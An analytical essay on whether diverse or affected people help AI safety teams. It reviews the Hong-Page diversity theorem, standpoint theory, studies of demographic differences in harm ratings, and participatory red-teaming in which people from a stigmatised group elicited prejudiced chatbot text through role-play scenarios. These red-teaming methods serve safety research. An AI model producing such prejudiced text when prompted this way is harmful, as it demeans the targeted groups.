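In 2004 Page and the economist Lu Hong made the bolder claim that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. Advocates of diversity have cited it widely, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces. The claim rests on a computer simulation and a theorem, and critics have responded differently to each.

In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues reran a version of the simulation. Each problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random score from 1 to 100. A solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5. From a given starting point, it tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher score, and stops when none of its steps helps. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, until no solver can improve the result. Over 1,000 runs,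 groups of nine random solvers reached an average score of 94.82, while groups of the nine individually best solvers reached 92.53. The random group scored higher in 97.6% of runs.

The random groups won because the best solvers were too alike. On one loop, all nine of them used the steps 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly explains that members of a diverse group set off in more directions and are less likely to get stuck at the same time.

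The theorem is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that it barely goes beyond its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes fails, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. Thompson gives an example in which rolls of a die pick from six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and the six together always find the answer. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty solvers will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every solver with fifty copies of one, and Thompson concludes that it has no bearing on hiring. She also found that the theorem as stated is false unless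 every point has a different score.

Thompson also criticized the simulation. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group, and she concluded that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and says her argument fails because of how people conceive of and measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of her objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and accuses her of not appreciating how social scientists use mathematics, but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends her criticism and proves an "Ability Trumps Diversity" theorem from different premises. Since changing the premises can reverse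 the conclusion, a company can't use either theorem to decide whom to hire.

Grim and his co-authors offer the most useful reply because they varied the problem. On a random loop, a solver that does well on one problem does no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When the researchers made the loops smoother, so that nearby points had similar scores, skill carried over from one problem to another and groups of the best solvers beat random groups. When the researchers gave solvers a larger range of possible steps, random groups did better again, and groups that mixed strong and random solvers did well when all members searched at once. The published version, *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), advises against generalizing too broadly from such results.

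Hong and Page's model does not concern gender, race or exposure to harm. As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* points out, it is about how people represent a problem and search for solutions, and confusing this with other kinds of diversity leads to unjustified conclusions. The model also leaves out two of the main difficulties for a safety team. In the model, all solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, whereas people often disagree about whether a stricter filter is an improvement. Each solver also builds on the previous one's result without doubting it, so Fricker's problem can't arise. The model fits best when a team searches for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, because testers who all learned the same tricks will probably find the same faults.

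### Who gets into the room

Even if affected people know more, the ones a company hires may not be very affected. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. He describes a phone call with a journalist who had given up a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black, and who offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor who had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. Many of the things that made his life different from its residents' lives were also the reasons she was talking to him.

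He traces this to selection. His parents came to the United States from Nigeria after a 1965 law gave preference to skilled workers. He writes that about 112,000 Nigerian Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Each stage of education and hiring filters out more of the people most exposed. Deferring to those who remain can lead to what he calls elite capture, in which the best-off members of a group control its agenda and resources.

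An engineer on a safety team in San Francisco might have grown up in a wealthy part of Lagos, gone to an English-speaking school and taken a doctorate in the United States. If she speaks Yoruba, she can still tell when a chatbot's Yoruba is stilted or when it has misunderstood a proverb, despite her wealthy upbringing and her move abroad. She may also have used voice software that can't follow her accent, or gone through automated checks on a visa application. But she may know no more than her Californian colleagues about a lending app that threatens a market trader's relatives when he misses a payment, and she may not know any Hausa. If her colleagues asked her what Nigerians think and then considered the matter closed, they would be making a mistake, and they might have been better off knowing that they had no idea.

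So Táíwò's objection works against treating the engineer as a representative, but it doesn't show that hiring her was pointless. He grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, because the person in the room may well know more than the others there. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches anything, writing that "oppression is not a prep school" and that pain can make people short-sighted and self-absorbed.

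He instead recommends building new institutions for gathering information, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The city switched its supply to the Flint River in April 2014, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environment department had fifty trained scientists, but it insisted that the water was safe and later produced a doctored report on lead levels. The official in charge of the switch was African American, like many of the people it poisoned. Residents had noticed the problem first, but they needed a laboratory to prove that the water contained lead. They recruited outside scientists and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and the laboratory results showed that the report was false.

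### Disagreement and essentialism

Members of a group often disagree about what harms them. Some gay men want a filter to block a slur that others use affectionately about themselves, so a team that consults gay men will get conflicting answers. Collins writes that class, region, age and sexual orientation lead Black women to experience and express common themes differently. Harding goes further and says that women's lives are in some respects opposed to one another, and that researchers should start from many of them.

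The best reply to the objection is that standpoint theorists are looking for questions, and disagreement can be a good source of them. If two gay men disagree about a slur, the team learns that the speaker and the setting matter, which a single rule would ignore. But a filter must eventually block the message or let it through, and standpoint theory doesn't determine whose preference should win, which is a question of legitimacy more than knowledge.

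*Standpoint Theory*, by Wylie and Sismondo, describes a related criticism that claiming privileged knowledge for a group requires assuming its members share some essential nature. Harding herself similarly criticized feminist theories in 1986 for tracing a distinctively female way of thinking to early childhood. She pointed out that advocates of a pan-African world view attributed much the same traits to both African men and women.

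Wylie answers that standpoint theorists need not assume essentialism. A social location consists of the work people do, the power others have over them and the conditions they live in, all of which are products of history and can change. A man who starts caring for a disabled parent will notice things about hospital booking systems that he used to miss. This is a good defence of the theory, but a company can still apply the theory in an essentialist way, for example by hiring a woman on the assumption that she will spot harms to women. It would be safer to ask which systems a candidate has had to depend on, and what went wrong.

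### When exposure should help

Wylie's later paper *Feminist philosophy of science* describes standpoint theory as a framework for investigating where social position affects what people know, and she expects the answer to vary by problem. The arguments so far suggest where affected people might do better, and rating and red-teaming experiments can test whether they do.

Exposure should help most when a harm is subtle. Nobody needs to have survived a bombing to see the danger in a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb. But suppose a maid whose visa is tied to her employer asks a chatbot what to do about unpaid wages, and it advises her to resign. The answer looks sensible, and a typical reviewer might approve it. Someone who has held such a visa would see at once that resigning could get the maid deported.

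Exposure should also help when the harm depends on context that is hard to write down. Sap's annotators judged tweets differently after learning one fact about dialect, which a company can easily add to its guidelines. It is much harder to list which nicknames for a neighbouring ethnic group are friendly, which are insults and which came back into use just before the last election riots. That knowledge is local and keeps changing, so a team may need regular contact with people who have it.

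Finally, exposure to a harm helps people understand it only if they can see it. A user can usually tell when a chatbot has misunderstood her. But if a scoring system rejects a man's loan application, he sees only the rejection, and an auditor with everyone's records is better placed to discover that the system treats people like him unfairly. A user could see that a dialect filter had removed her joke, but it took Davidson and colleagues' comparison of rates to show that this was more likely to happen to people who wrote the way she did.

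## Do members of affected groups detect harms that others miss?

Researchers have tested the knowledge version of the argument with two kinds of task. In recognition tasks, people judge whether an AI system's text or images are harmful. In elicitation tasks, usually called red-teaming, they try to make the system produce something harmful to find its weaknesses. A woman may recognise a sexist insult at once but be bad at getting a chatbot to write one, so evidence that affected people are good judges doesn't show that they would be good red-teamers.

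### Do groups rate outputs differently?

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected over 2.5 million ratings from almost 300 people on 1,340 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The most useful part for comparing groups is a set of 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. Raters answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, each conversation still had 104 ratings. Most annotation projects collect three to five per item, which is too few to compare groups.

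A difference between two groups' ratings could easily be an accident of who signed up. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check. The researchers divide how well a group's members agree with one another by how well they agree with everyone else, so a result of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. Agreement is scored so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Latina raters scored 0.238 among themselves and 0.199 with others, a ratio of about 1.20. The researchers then shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, leaving the ratings as they are, and count how often a random group gets a result as extreme as the real one.

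Across the 350 conversations, age and gender made no significant difference to the index on their own. Latino raters were the only ethnic group with a significantly raised index, at 1.14. Combinations of ethnicity and gender had larger effects. White men had the highest index, 1.26, because they shared a strong tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one, compared with a little under two to one for all raters. Asian women had an index of 0.54, meaning that they agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so a company that hired one Asian woman would learn little about what other Asian women thought. There were just nine White men and nine Asian women, and only the White men's index remained significant after a correction for testing many groups at once.

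Aroyo and colleagues likewise concluded that some demographic traits matter more than others. Which ones matter also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated offensive social media posts, and found significant differences by age and for most regions. A company therefore can't decide once, for all tasks, which kinds of people to recruit.

For images, the differences between groups are mostly small. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them. *Whose View of Safety?* describes the resulting dataset, DIVE. The probability that a woman's score was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the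 youngest generation compared with the oldest.

These figures come from asking raters how harmful they themselves found an image. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find it, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. So part of the disagreement is about personal reactions, and people may be able to anticipate some reactions they don't share.

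Groups that differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety review 100 times, each time drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that everyone else would have passed, or about one in eighteen of the 450 images in that category. The researchers chose images that had divided earlier reviewers, so the proportion would probably be lower among ordinary images. But this is fairly direct evidence that a panel without members of a group will overlook some things that bother that group.

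### Rating and attacking in the same study

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) is the study that best separates recognizing harms from eliciting them. Its participants were 313 US residents, of whom 225 red-teamed an unnamed chatbot and 286 rated the results (many did both). The red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. Software wrote the instructions for each attack by combining randomly chosen elements, such as the rule to break, how hard to push and what sort of user to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also chose a target group by ethnicity, gender or both.

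Members of the target group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest. Members normally rated the conversations too, but the researchers collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison. The table shows the results for both tasks. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | Group members | Outsiders | p-value |
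|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the hate speech rule as broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Rated the stereotype rule as broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attack broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

For the two rules together, members saw a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 38% or 39%, a significant difference. (The running text of the paper gives 30% for outsiders, but both of its tables contradict this.)

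Members of affected groups reported more hate speech than outsiders did, but not significantly more stereotyping. This is surprising because stereotypes are often subtle, and exposure ought to help most with subtle harms. The raters' written explanations fit that expectation better. Members more often objected when a conversation alluded to their group indirectly or attributed a flattering trait to it. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as a sign that no rule had been broken. The instructions may also explain some of the gap. In an example that Weidinger and colleagues published, raters read that a group's own members are best placed to judge harm to it, which could encourage members to look harder.

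The attack success rates show no clear advantage for members or outsiders. Members more often got some rule broken, outsiders more often got the assigned rule broken, and chance could explain both differences. The researchers had expected members to write more realistic attacks because they would know the insults and stereotypes aimed at them.

This is only one comparison, and it has two weaknesses as a test of whether members' knowledge helps them find harms that others miss. First, everyone received instructions naming the group and the rule, so outsiders didn't have to think of the problem themselves, which may be the hardest part. Second, success rates don't show whether members and outsiders found the same failures. A safety team would benefit if members found a kind of stereotype that no outsider thought to try, even if members and outsiders succeeded equally often.

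### Is a higher rating more accurate?

STAR reports how much each group flagged, but nobody had an independent record of which conversations were harmful, so the hate speech result doesn't show whether group members detect more harm. For example, suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 replies are harmful. One rater flags 40 replies, including 16 of the harmful ones, and another flags 20, including the same 16. The first rater has flagged twice as many replies without detecting any more harm.

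In some studies, group members give lower toxicity ratings than outsiders do. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the group discussed in each post and three outsiders rated it. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic. If the members were right, hiring more of them would make some filters stricter and others more lenient. More lenient filters could benefit speakers of African American English, for example.

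Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, but panels of three would often disagree by chance. If 30% of all people would call a certain post toxic, a random panel of three would have a majority for "toxic" about 22% of the time, and two panels from this same population would reach different verdicts about 34% of the time. The underlying ratings did differ significantly, however, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

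Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders accept something that members find toxic, and "amplified harm" when outsiders object to something that members find benign. They treat the members' labels as the correct answers, and by that standard existing moderation tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average. That standard is reasonable for a filter meant to protect those members, but using it to test who detects harm better would be circular, because every disagreement would count as the outsiders' error.

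Members of the same group also disagree about what is harmful. Disabled people in India rated comments about disability as more toxic and more ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) than disabled people in the United States did, according to *Disability Across Cultures* (2025). Their ratings were higher for both ableist and non-ableist comments, which suggests that they used the scale more strictly, more than that they were better at detecting prejudice. Yet they also read some comments as sincere encouragement because they considered the speaker's intent. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, warns that comparing members with outsiders hides such differences because it assumes that everyone in a group experiences hate in the same way.

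Comparisons with experts are just as mixed. For 30% of the conversations in DICES, in-house safety experts chose "unsafe" while a majority of the diverse raters chose "safe". The reverse happened for only 4%. In Rastogi and colleagues' study of images, by contrast, reviewers trained in safety policy passed many of the "bias" images that the diverse raters found harmful. Nobody recorded those reviewers' demographics, so the cause could be their training or a lack of exposure to the harms.

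How a company combines ratings can matter as much as whom it recruits, because an average or a majority vote can hide the judgments of the few raters who recognise a harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues for modelling the targeted group's ratings separately, which recovers information that a majority vote discards. STAR used a cheaper alternative. When two raters differed sharply, a third read both explanations before giving a verdict, and often agreed with parts of each.

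Whether a rating can be accurate depends on the harm. The reaction of the people an insult targets is part of the harm, which gives their judgement a special authority even when they disagree among themselves. Advice can usually be checked against facts. A lawyer can establish whether a maid on a tied visa risks deportation by resigning, however people rate the chatbot's answer. A much fairer test of whether affected people know about harms that others miss would be to show a few hundred chatbot answers about visas, benefits or medicines to people who have depended on those things and people who haven't, then have specialists check which errors each group caught. None of these experiments did that. Most of them concern offensive content in English, rated by people in North America, and they provide little evidence about whether a Hausa speaker would catch dangerous advice that a translator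 missed.

### Experience that raters don't use

Belonging to a group may also be too crude a measure of what a person knows. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender, intended to be ones that people with direct experience might read differently. They recruited 104 people, half of whom had relevant experience according to a screening questionnaire. The participants with experience said the posts felt more relevant to their lives, but their harm ratings were about the same as everyone else's (p = 0.61).

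This counts against the knowledge version, because the researchers picked posts that should have favoured it. But with 52 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The screening was also very broad. For the posts on gender and sexuality, any woman counted as having lived experience, whether or not she had ever faced the kind of hostility a given post hinted at.

The other half of the experiment suggests that people may have relevant experience and not use it. Before rating anything, 60 of the participants talked briefly with a chatbot about how the topic affected their lives, and software turned their answers into a short first-person account they could reread while rating. They gave higher harm ratings than the other participants (3.12 compared with 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed less with one another. In a sample of their written explanations, 51%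 cited the rater's own situation or knowledge, compared with 21% among those who hadn't talked with the chatbot.

This fits Wylie's distinction between having a social location and having thought about what it reveals. The conversation also had a larger effect on people without the screened experience, which complicates the case for recruiting by group. Some of them drew on their class or the region where they grew up, which the researchers had not screened for. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have taken a conversation about identity as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted. The fall in agreement makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because a hint should have pushed everyone in the same direction.

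### Turning discrimination into tests

Interviews with red-teamers show in more detail what affected people might contribute. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and their graduates can face discrimination in hiring and dating. The researchers chose the participants from 117 people who expressed interest, after asking about their experiences of the stereotype and excluding anyone with signs of trauma. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot express prejudice against people like them.

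Participants built their attacks from things that had happened to them or that they feared. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors who had graduated from prestigious universities, and made up a scene in which such a parent interviews a tutor. Others used scenes of job interviews, family meals and blind dates. Several said they knew from experience what to ask next, and that an outsider wouldn't have known. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

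However, the study included no outsiders or other control group. It shows that people can turn experiences of discrimination into plausible tests, but not that outsiders would have done worse. Its 63% success rate can't be compared with the rates in STAR, because the participants judged their own attacks and used different chatbots.

The psychological effects are better documented. Participants filled in standard questionnaires before and after the session. The effect sizes below are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

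| Measure | Change after the session | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Increased | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Increased | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Increased | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Decreased | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Some began to accept what the chatbot had written about them, because they took it to reflect what most Koreans privately think. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from being the target and how much from reading nasty text for 45 minutes. The researchers didn't check whether the distress lasted.

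Most participants were nevertheless glad to have taken part, and 14 said the session was too short. In interviews they described pride in their skill, a more critical attitude to AI and a sense that they were protecting others. These accounts are evidence that they felt a gain in agency, but no questionnaire measured it. They were also volunteers talking to the people who had run the session, which may have inclined them to be positive.

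The drawbacks of this work are therefore clearer than its advantage over using outsiders, which is a reason to be careful about asking people to spend hours provoking abuse of their own group. A company could instead ask them to suggest scenarios and judge a sample of the results, and leave the repeated attacks to other testers or to software. This would keep most of what the Korean participants contributed, but it might lose the follow-up questions they thought of while testing.

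Judging the results is unpleasant too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* recommends fair pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, and mental-health support. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to look at it. Based on their own sessions, Kim and colleagues suggest teaching participants beforehand how chatbots come to produce biased text, and counting a chatbot's good responses as achievements, so that participants don't succeed only when the chatbot insults them.

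### Can simulated people stand in?

Another way to spare people is to give a language model a persona, such as "a South Asian woman in her fifties", and have it rate outputs as that person supposedly would. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model and compared its ratings with those of real people in each group. They used a correlation that is 1 when two sets of ratings put the images in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.02 without a persona to 0.23 with one, and adding examples of real ratings barely changed it further.

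This is weak, though real people also disagreed a lot about these images, so even a perfect imitation of one rater would match the others poorly. The improvement was about the same for every group. The averages don't show whether a "Black woman" persona came closer to Black women than to anyone else, or whether a persona of any kind would have made the model better at the task. The model was also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which might do much better.

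Even a stronger model won't reliably predict a person's ratings from demographic labels alone. Earlier research that Munir and colleagues review found that demographic traits predict an individual's ratings poorly, and that the person's own past ratings predict them far better. If a researcher can't tell much about how someone will rate an image from knowing that she is a 50-year-old South Asian woman, a model can't either. For the same reason, companies that recruit human raters only by demographic category may know little about how those raters will judge an image.

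AI may be more useful when it doesn't take on a persona. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had 110 disabled people mark ableist language in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the combined human annotations with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They agreed with both sets equally often. They preferred the AI's annotations, mainly for their consistency and accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

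The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human writers, who had to write two or three sentences, like a spell checker, and leave out personal anecdotes. This removed much of what lived experience might have added. Models of that period also did worse on a related task. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) found that AI systems rated 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people as less toxic than disabled people did.

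Smith and colleagues present AI as a complement to disabled people's expertise, and a first check by software could reduce how much abuse people have to read. But the evidence that the AI's annotations were good came from disabled people. A model can also draw only on what someone has written down, so it will be least reliable for local and fast-changing knowledge. And even a very accurate persona wouldn't give anyone a say in the decision, which the legitimacy version of the argument requires.

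## Which harms does published safety research cover?

The experiments on raters and red-teamers began with harms that researchers had already chosen to study. The argument's third premise is that this choice depends on what safety workers notice and care about. Published papers and company policies are a partial record of these choices because companies don't publish all of their testing, but anyone can count what is published.

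### Counting 69,290 papers

For the most detailed count, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover natural language processing (software that handles human language) and three cover AI ethics. After dropping a few papers without usable abstracts, they had 69,290 papers.

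A language model then sorted the papers in two passes. In the first, it assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Borderline papers stayed in as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 candidates. In the second, the model used a longer prompt to rate how central the safety or ethics concern was, and papers that treated it as a side issue were dropped. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, with "safety" in the narrow sense. For each of these, the model also recorded the paper's methods and evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or groups, and how it treated race.

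Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. That year they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. In a separate count of the three largest machine-learning conferences, the share rose similarly, from 0.7% to 6.1%, and was 8.3% for the two held by mid-2026. The second count is not fully independent confirmation, because it used a model from the same developer and almost the same four classes.

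The two groups of papers differ greatly in what their abstracts mention and what evidence they use:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Mention race | 0.4% (8 papers) | 10.5% (442 papers) |
| Name Black communities | 0 papers | 1.8% (77 papers) |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
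| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only in passing. Of the other two, one presents a method for looking inside image generators, which its inventors also used to analyse bias, and the other makes an argument about controlling advanced AI that draws on Indigenous thought.

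Silva's data only partly support her claim that researchers have documented harm to Black communities with the kinds of evidence that safety papers lack. Of the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21% use participants, 19% use deployed systems and 14% use audits, so at least 46% use none of the three. Her count also leaves out the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where Aroyo and colleagues published their collection of chatbot ratings, so the 1.1% figure probably understates how often safety researchers gather data from people.

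To check the labels, Silva had a second model, from a different developer, relabel samples of the papers. The models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases, on whether its abstract mentioned harm to people in 85%, and on whether it named Black communities in nearly all. One of the study's two authors then reviewed the disagreements and chose the first model's label in 96 of 131 cases. These checks make large random errors unlikely. But nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so mistakes they shared could have gone unnoticed, and the human judge was not independent.

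### How much follows from the definitions?

Under Silva's rules, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem, for example in a study of red-teaming. She acknowledges that a finding that research on race appears in ethics is therefore partly a result of these rules. She relies on three other measures that, she says, don't depend on the class label: how often safety papers deal with race at all, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where papers about race appear.

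The first measure has the same problem, because if the rules move most papers about racial bias out of the safety class, the papers left in it will rarely mention race. The exception for safety-minded bias research still allows some of these papers into the class, but almost none appear there. The class includes 91 papers that evaluate models for harm, a category that explicitly covers biased and unfair outputs, and none of them makes race a substantial topic. By a rough calculation, about six of the 246 safety papers that mention harm to people would name Black communities if they did so as often as ethics papers that mention harm. None does, which would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand.

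For the second measure, the model recorded whether each abstract described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 245 used ethics vocabulary alone and only three used any safety vocabulary. But the model received each paper's class before it classified the vocabulary, which could have influenced the results. Silva also contrasts describing a harm as bias with describing it as a safety problem, but a researcher who thinks racial bias is a safety problem may still call it "bias" because that is the usual word.

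The third measure is the most convincing because a paper's conference is a matter of record. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 focused on race. The four machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of all the papers but only 30 of those focused on race. However, the model checked for race only in papers classed as safety or ethics, so it would have missed a paper about a skin-cancer detector that fails on dark skin if the first pass had classed it as reliability. Where race research is published also reflects machine learning in general as much as it reflects safety researchers.

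The contrast between 11.3% of safety abstracts and 77.8% of ethics abstracts is weaker than it looks. Silva defines ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts will mention one. For safety papers, she doesn't count generic "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, so an abstract that mentioned only the risk of an engineered pandemic killing millions would count as not mentioning harm to people. The 11.3% figure is still useful as a measure of how often safety papers mention the kinds of harm that ethics researchers study. It is low partly because only 2% of interpretability papers, which study what happens inside a model, mention such harms. Without those papers, it would still be only about 16%.

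Reading only abstracts also misses some topics. Researchers who train a chatbot to refuse racist requests may test it on hundreds of slurs but mention only "harmful outputs" in the abstract. Silva says her figures describe what researchers in each field choose to highlight. That is a fair reading, but the figures can't show what those researchers tested.

By the same standard, safety researchers also neglect catastrophes, since only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) are mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, AI systems that scheme against their developers, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. In the separate count, the figure was 101 of 2,328 (4.3%). Most safety papers are about general methods, and 37% of the abstracts in Silva's study describe no harm. Both counts leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears, so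 a topic's absence from conference papers is weak evidence that safety workers don't care about it.

The results here also depend on how safety is defined. Silva compared her labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers. She put 81% of their ethics papers in her ethics class, but only 27% of their safety papers in her safety class. She classified most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning, and about 180 as ethics. Her claim that no safety paper names Black communities therefore applies only to papers that meet her narrow definition of safety.

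### Do the two fields work together?

In their own study, Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified each author the same way, using the combined keywords from all of that author's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

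They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen collaborators at random from the two groups combined, the figure would be about 51%.

The headline figure of 83.1% seems to leave out the people most likely to connect the fields, the "mixed" authors, who make up just over half of the network (51.0%). Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. Those percentages imply that for every 100 links between safety researchers, there are about 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two groups. Within-field links are then 177 of 213, which matches the 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors. However, a single ethics keyword in one safety paper is enough to make an author mixed,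 so far fewer than half may do serious work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure fell to 38.3% when they rewired the network at random, keeping each author's number of links, so the real network depends unusually heavily on a few people. But it was still 52.9% when they kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Those few people therefore connect the network as a whole, and the divide between the fields adds only a little to the dependence on them. Path lengths are better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The fields are partly separate, with a large and loosely defined group in between.

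### Which languages?

Comparing the languages that papers cover can reveal gaps in research without first drawing a line between safety and ethics. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main conferences on natural language processing. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) did not specify the language studied.

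Research on languages other than English has grown too, but unevenly. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to June 2025. The datasets in these studies covered 111 languages, but many appeared only once. Chinese was in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the languages with the most digital text and tools, while 7.7% included any language with almost none. The review left out papers on a single language, so it may have missed some tests built for one neglected language.

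A dataset can also include a language without testing for the harms its speakers face. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Native speakers had written all the material for only eight. Most of the rest mixed native writing with text translated from English or generated by software. For example, a test made by translating American insults into Bengali doesn't show whether a model recognises Bengali insults.

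Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, those with little digital text or few tests, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks of general ability. Mustafa and Wu picked those ten as examples of good practice, so the comparison doesn't show that ability tests cover such languages better overall. But native speakers have already helped to build ability tests in African languages, so a lack of speakers can't be the whole reason for the shortage of safety tests.

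*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages of other regions. In one of the studies, an OpenAI model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English benchmark would probably not include those products, so a translation of it wouldn't either.

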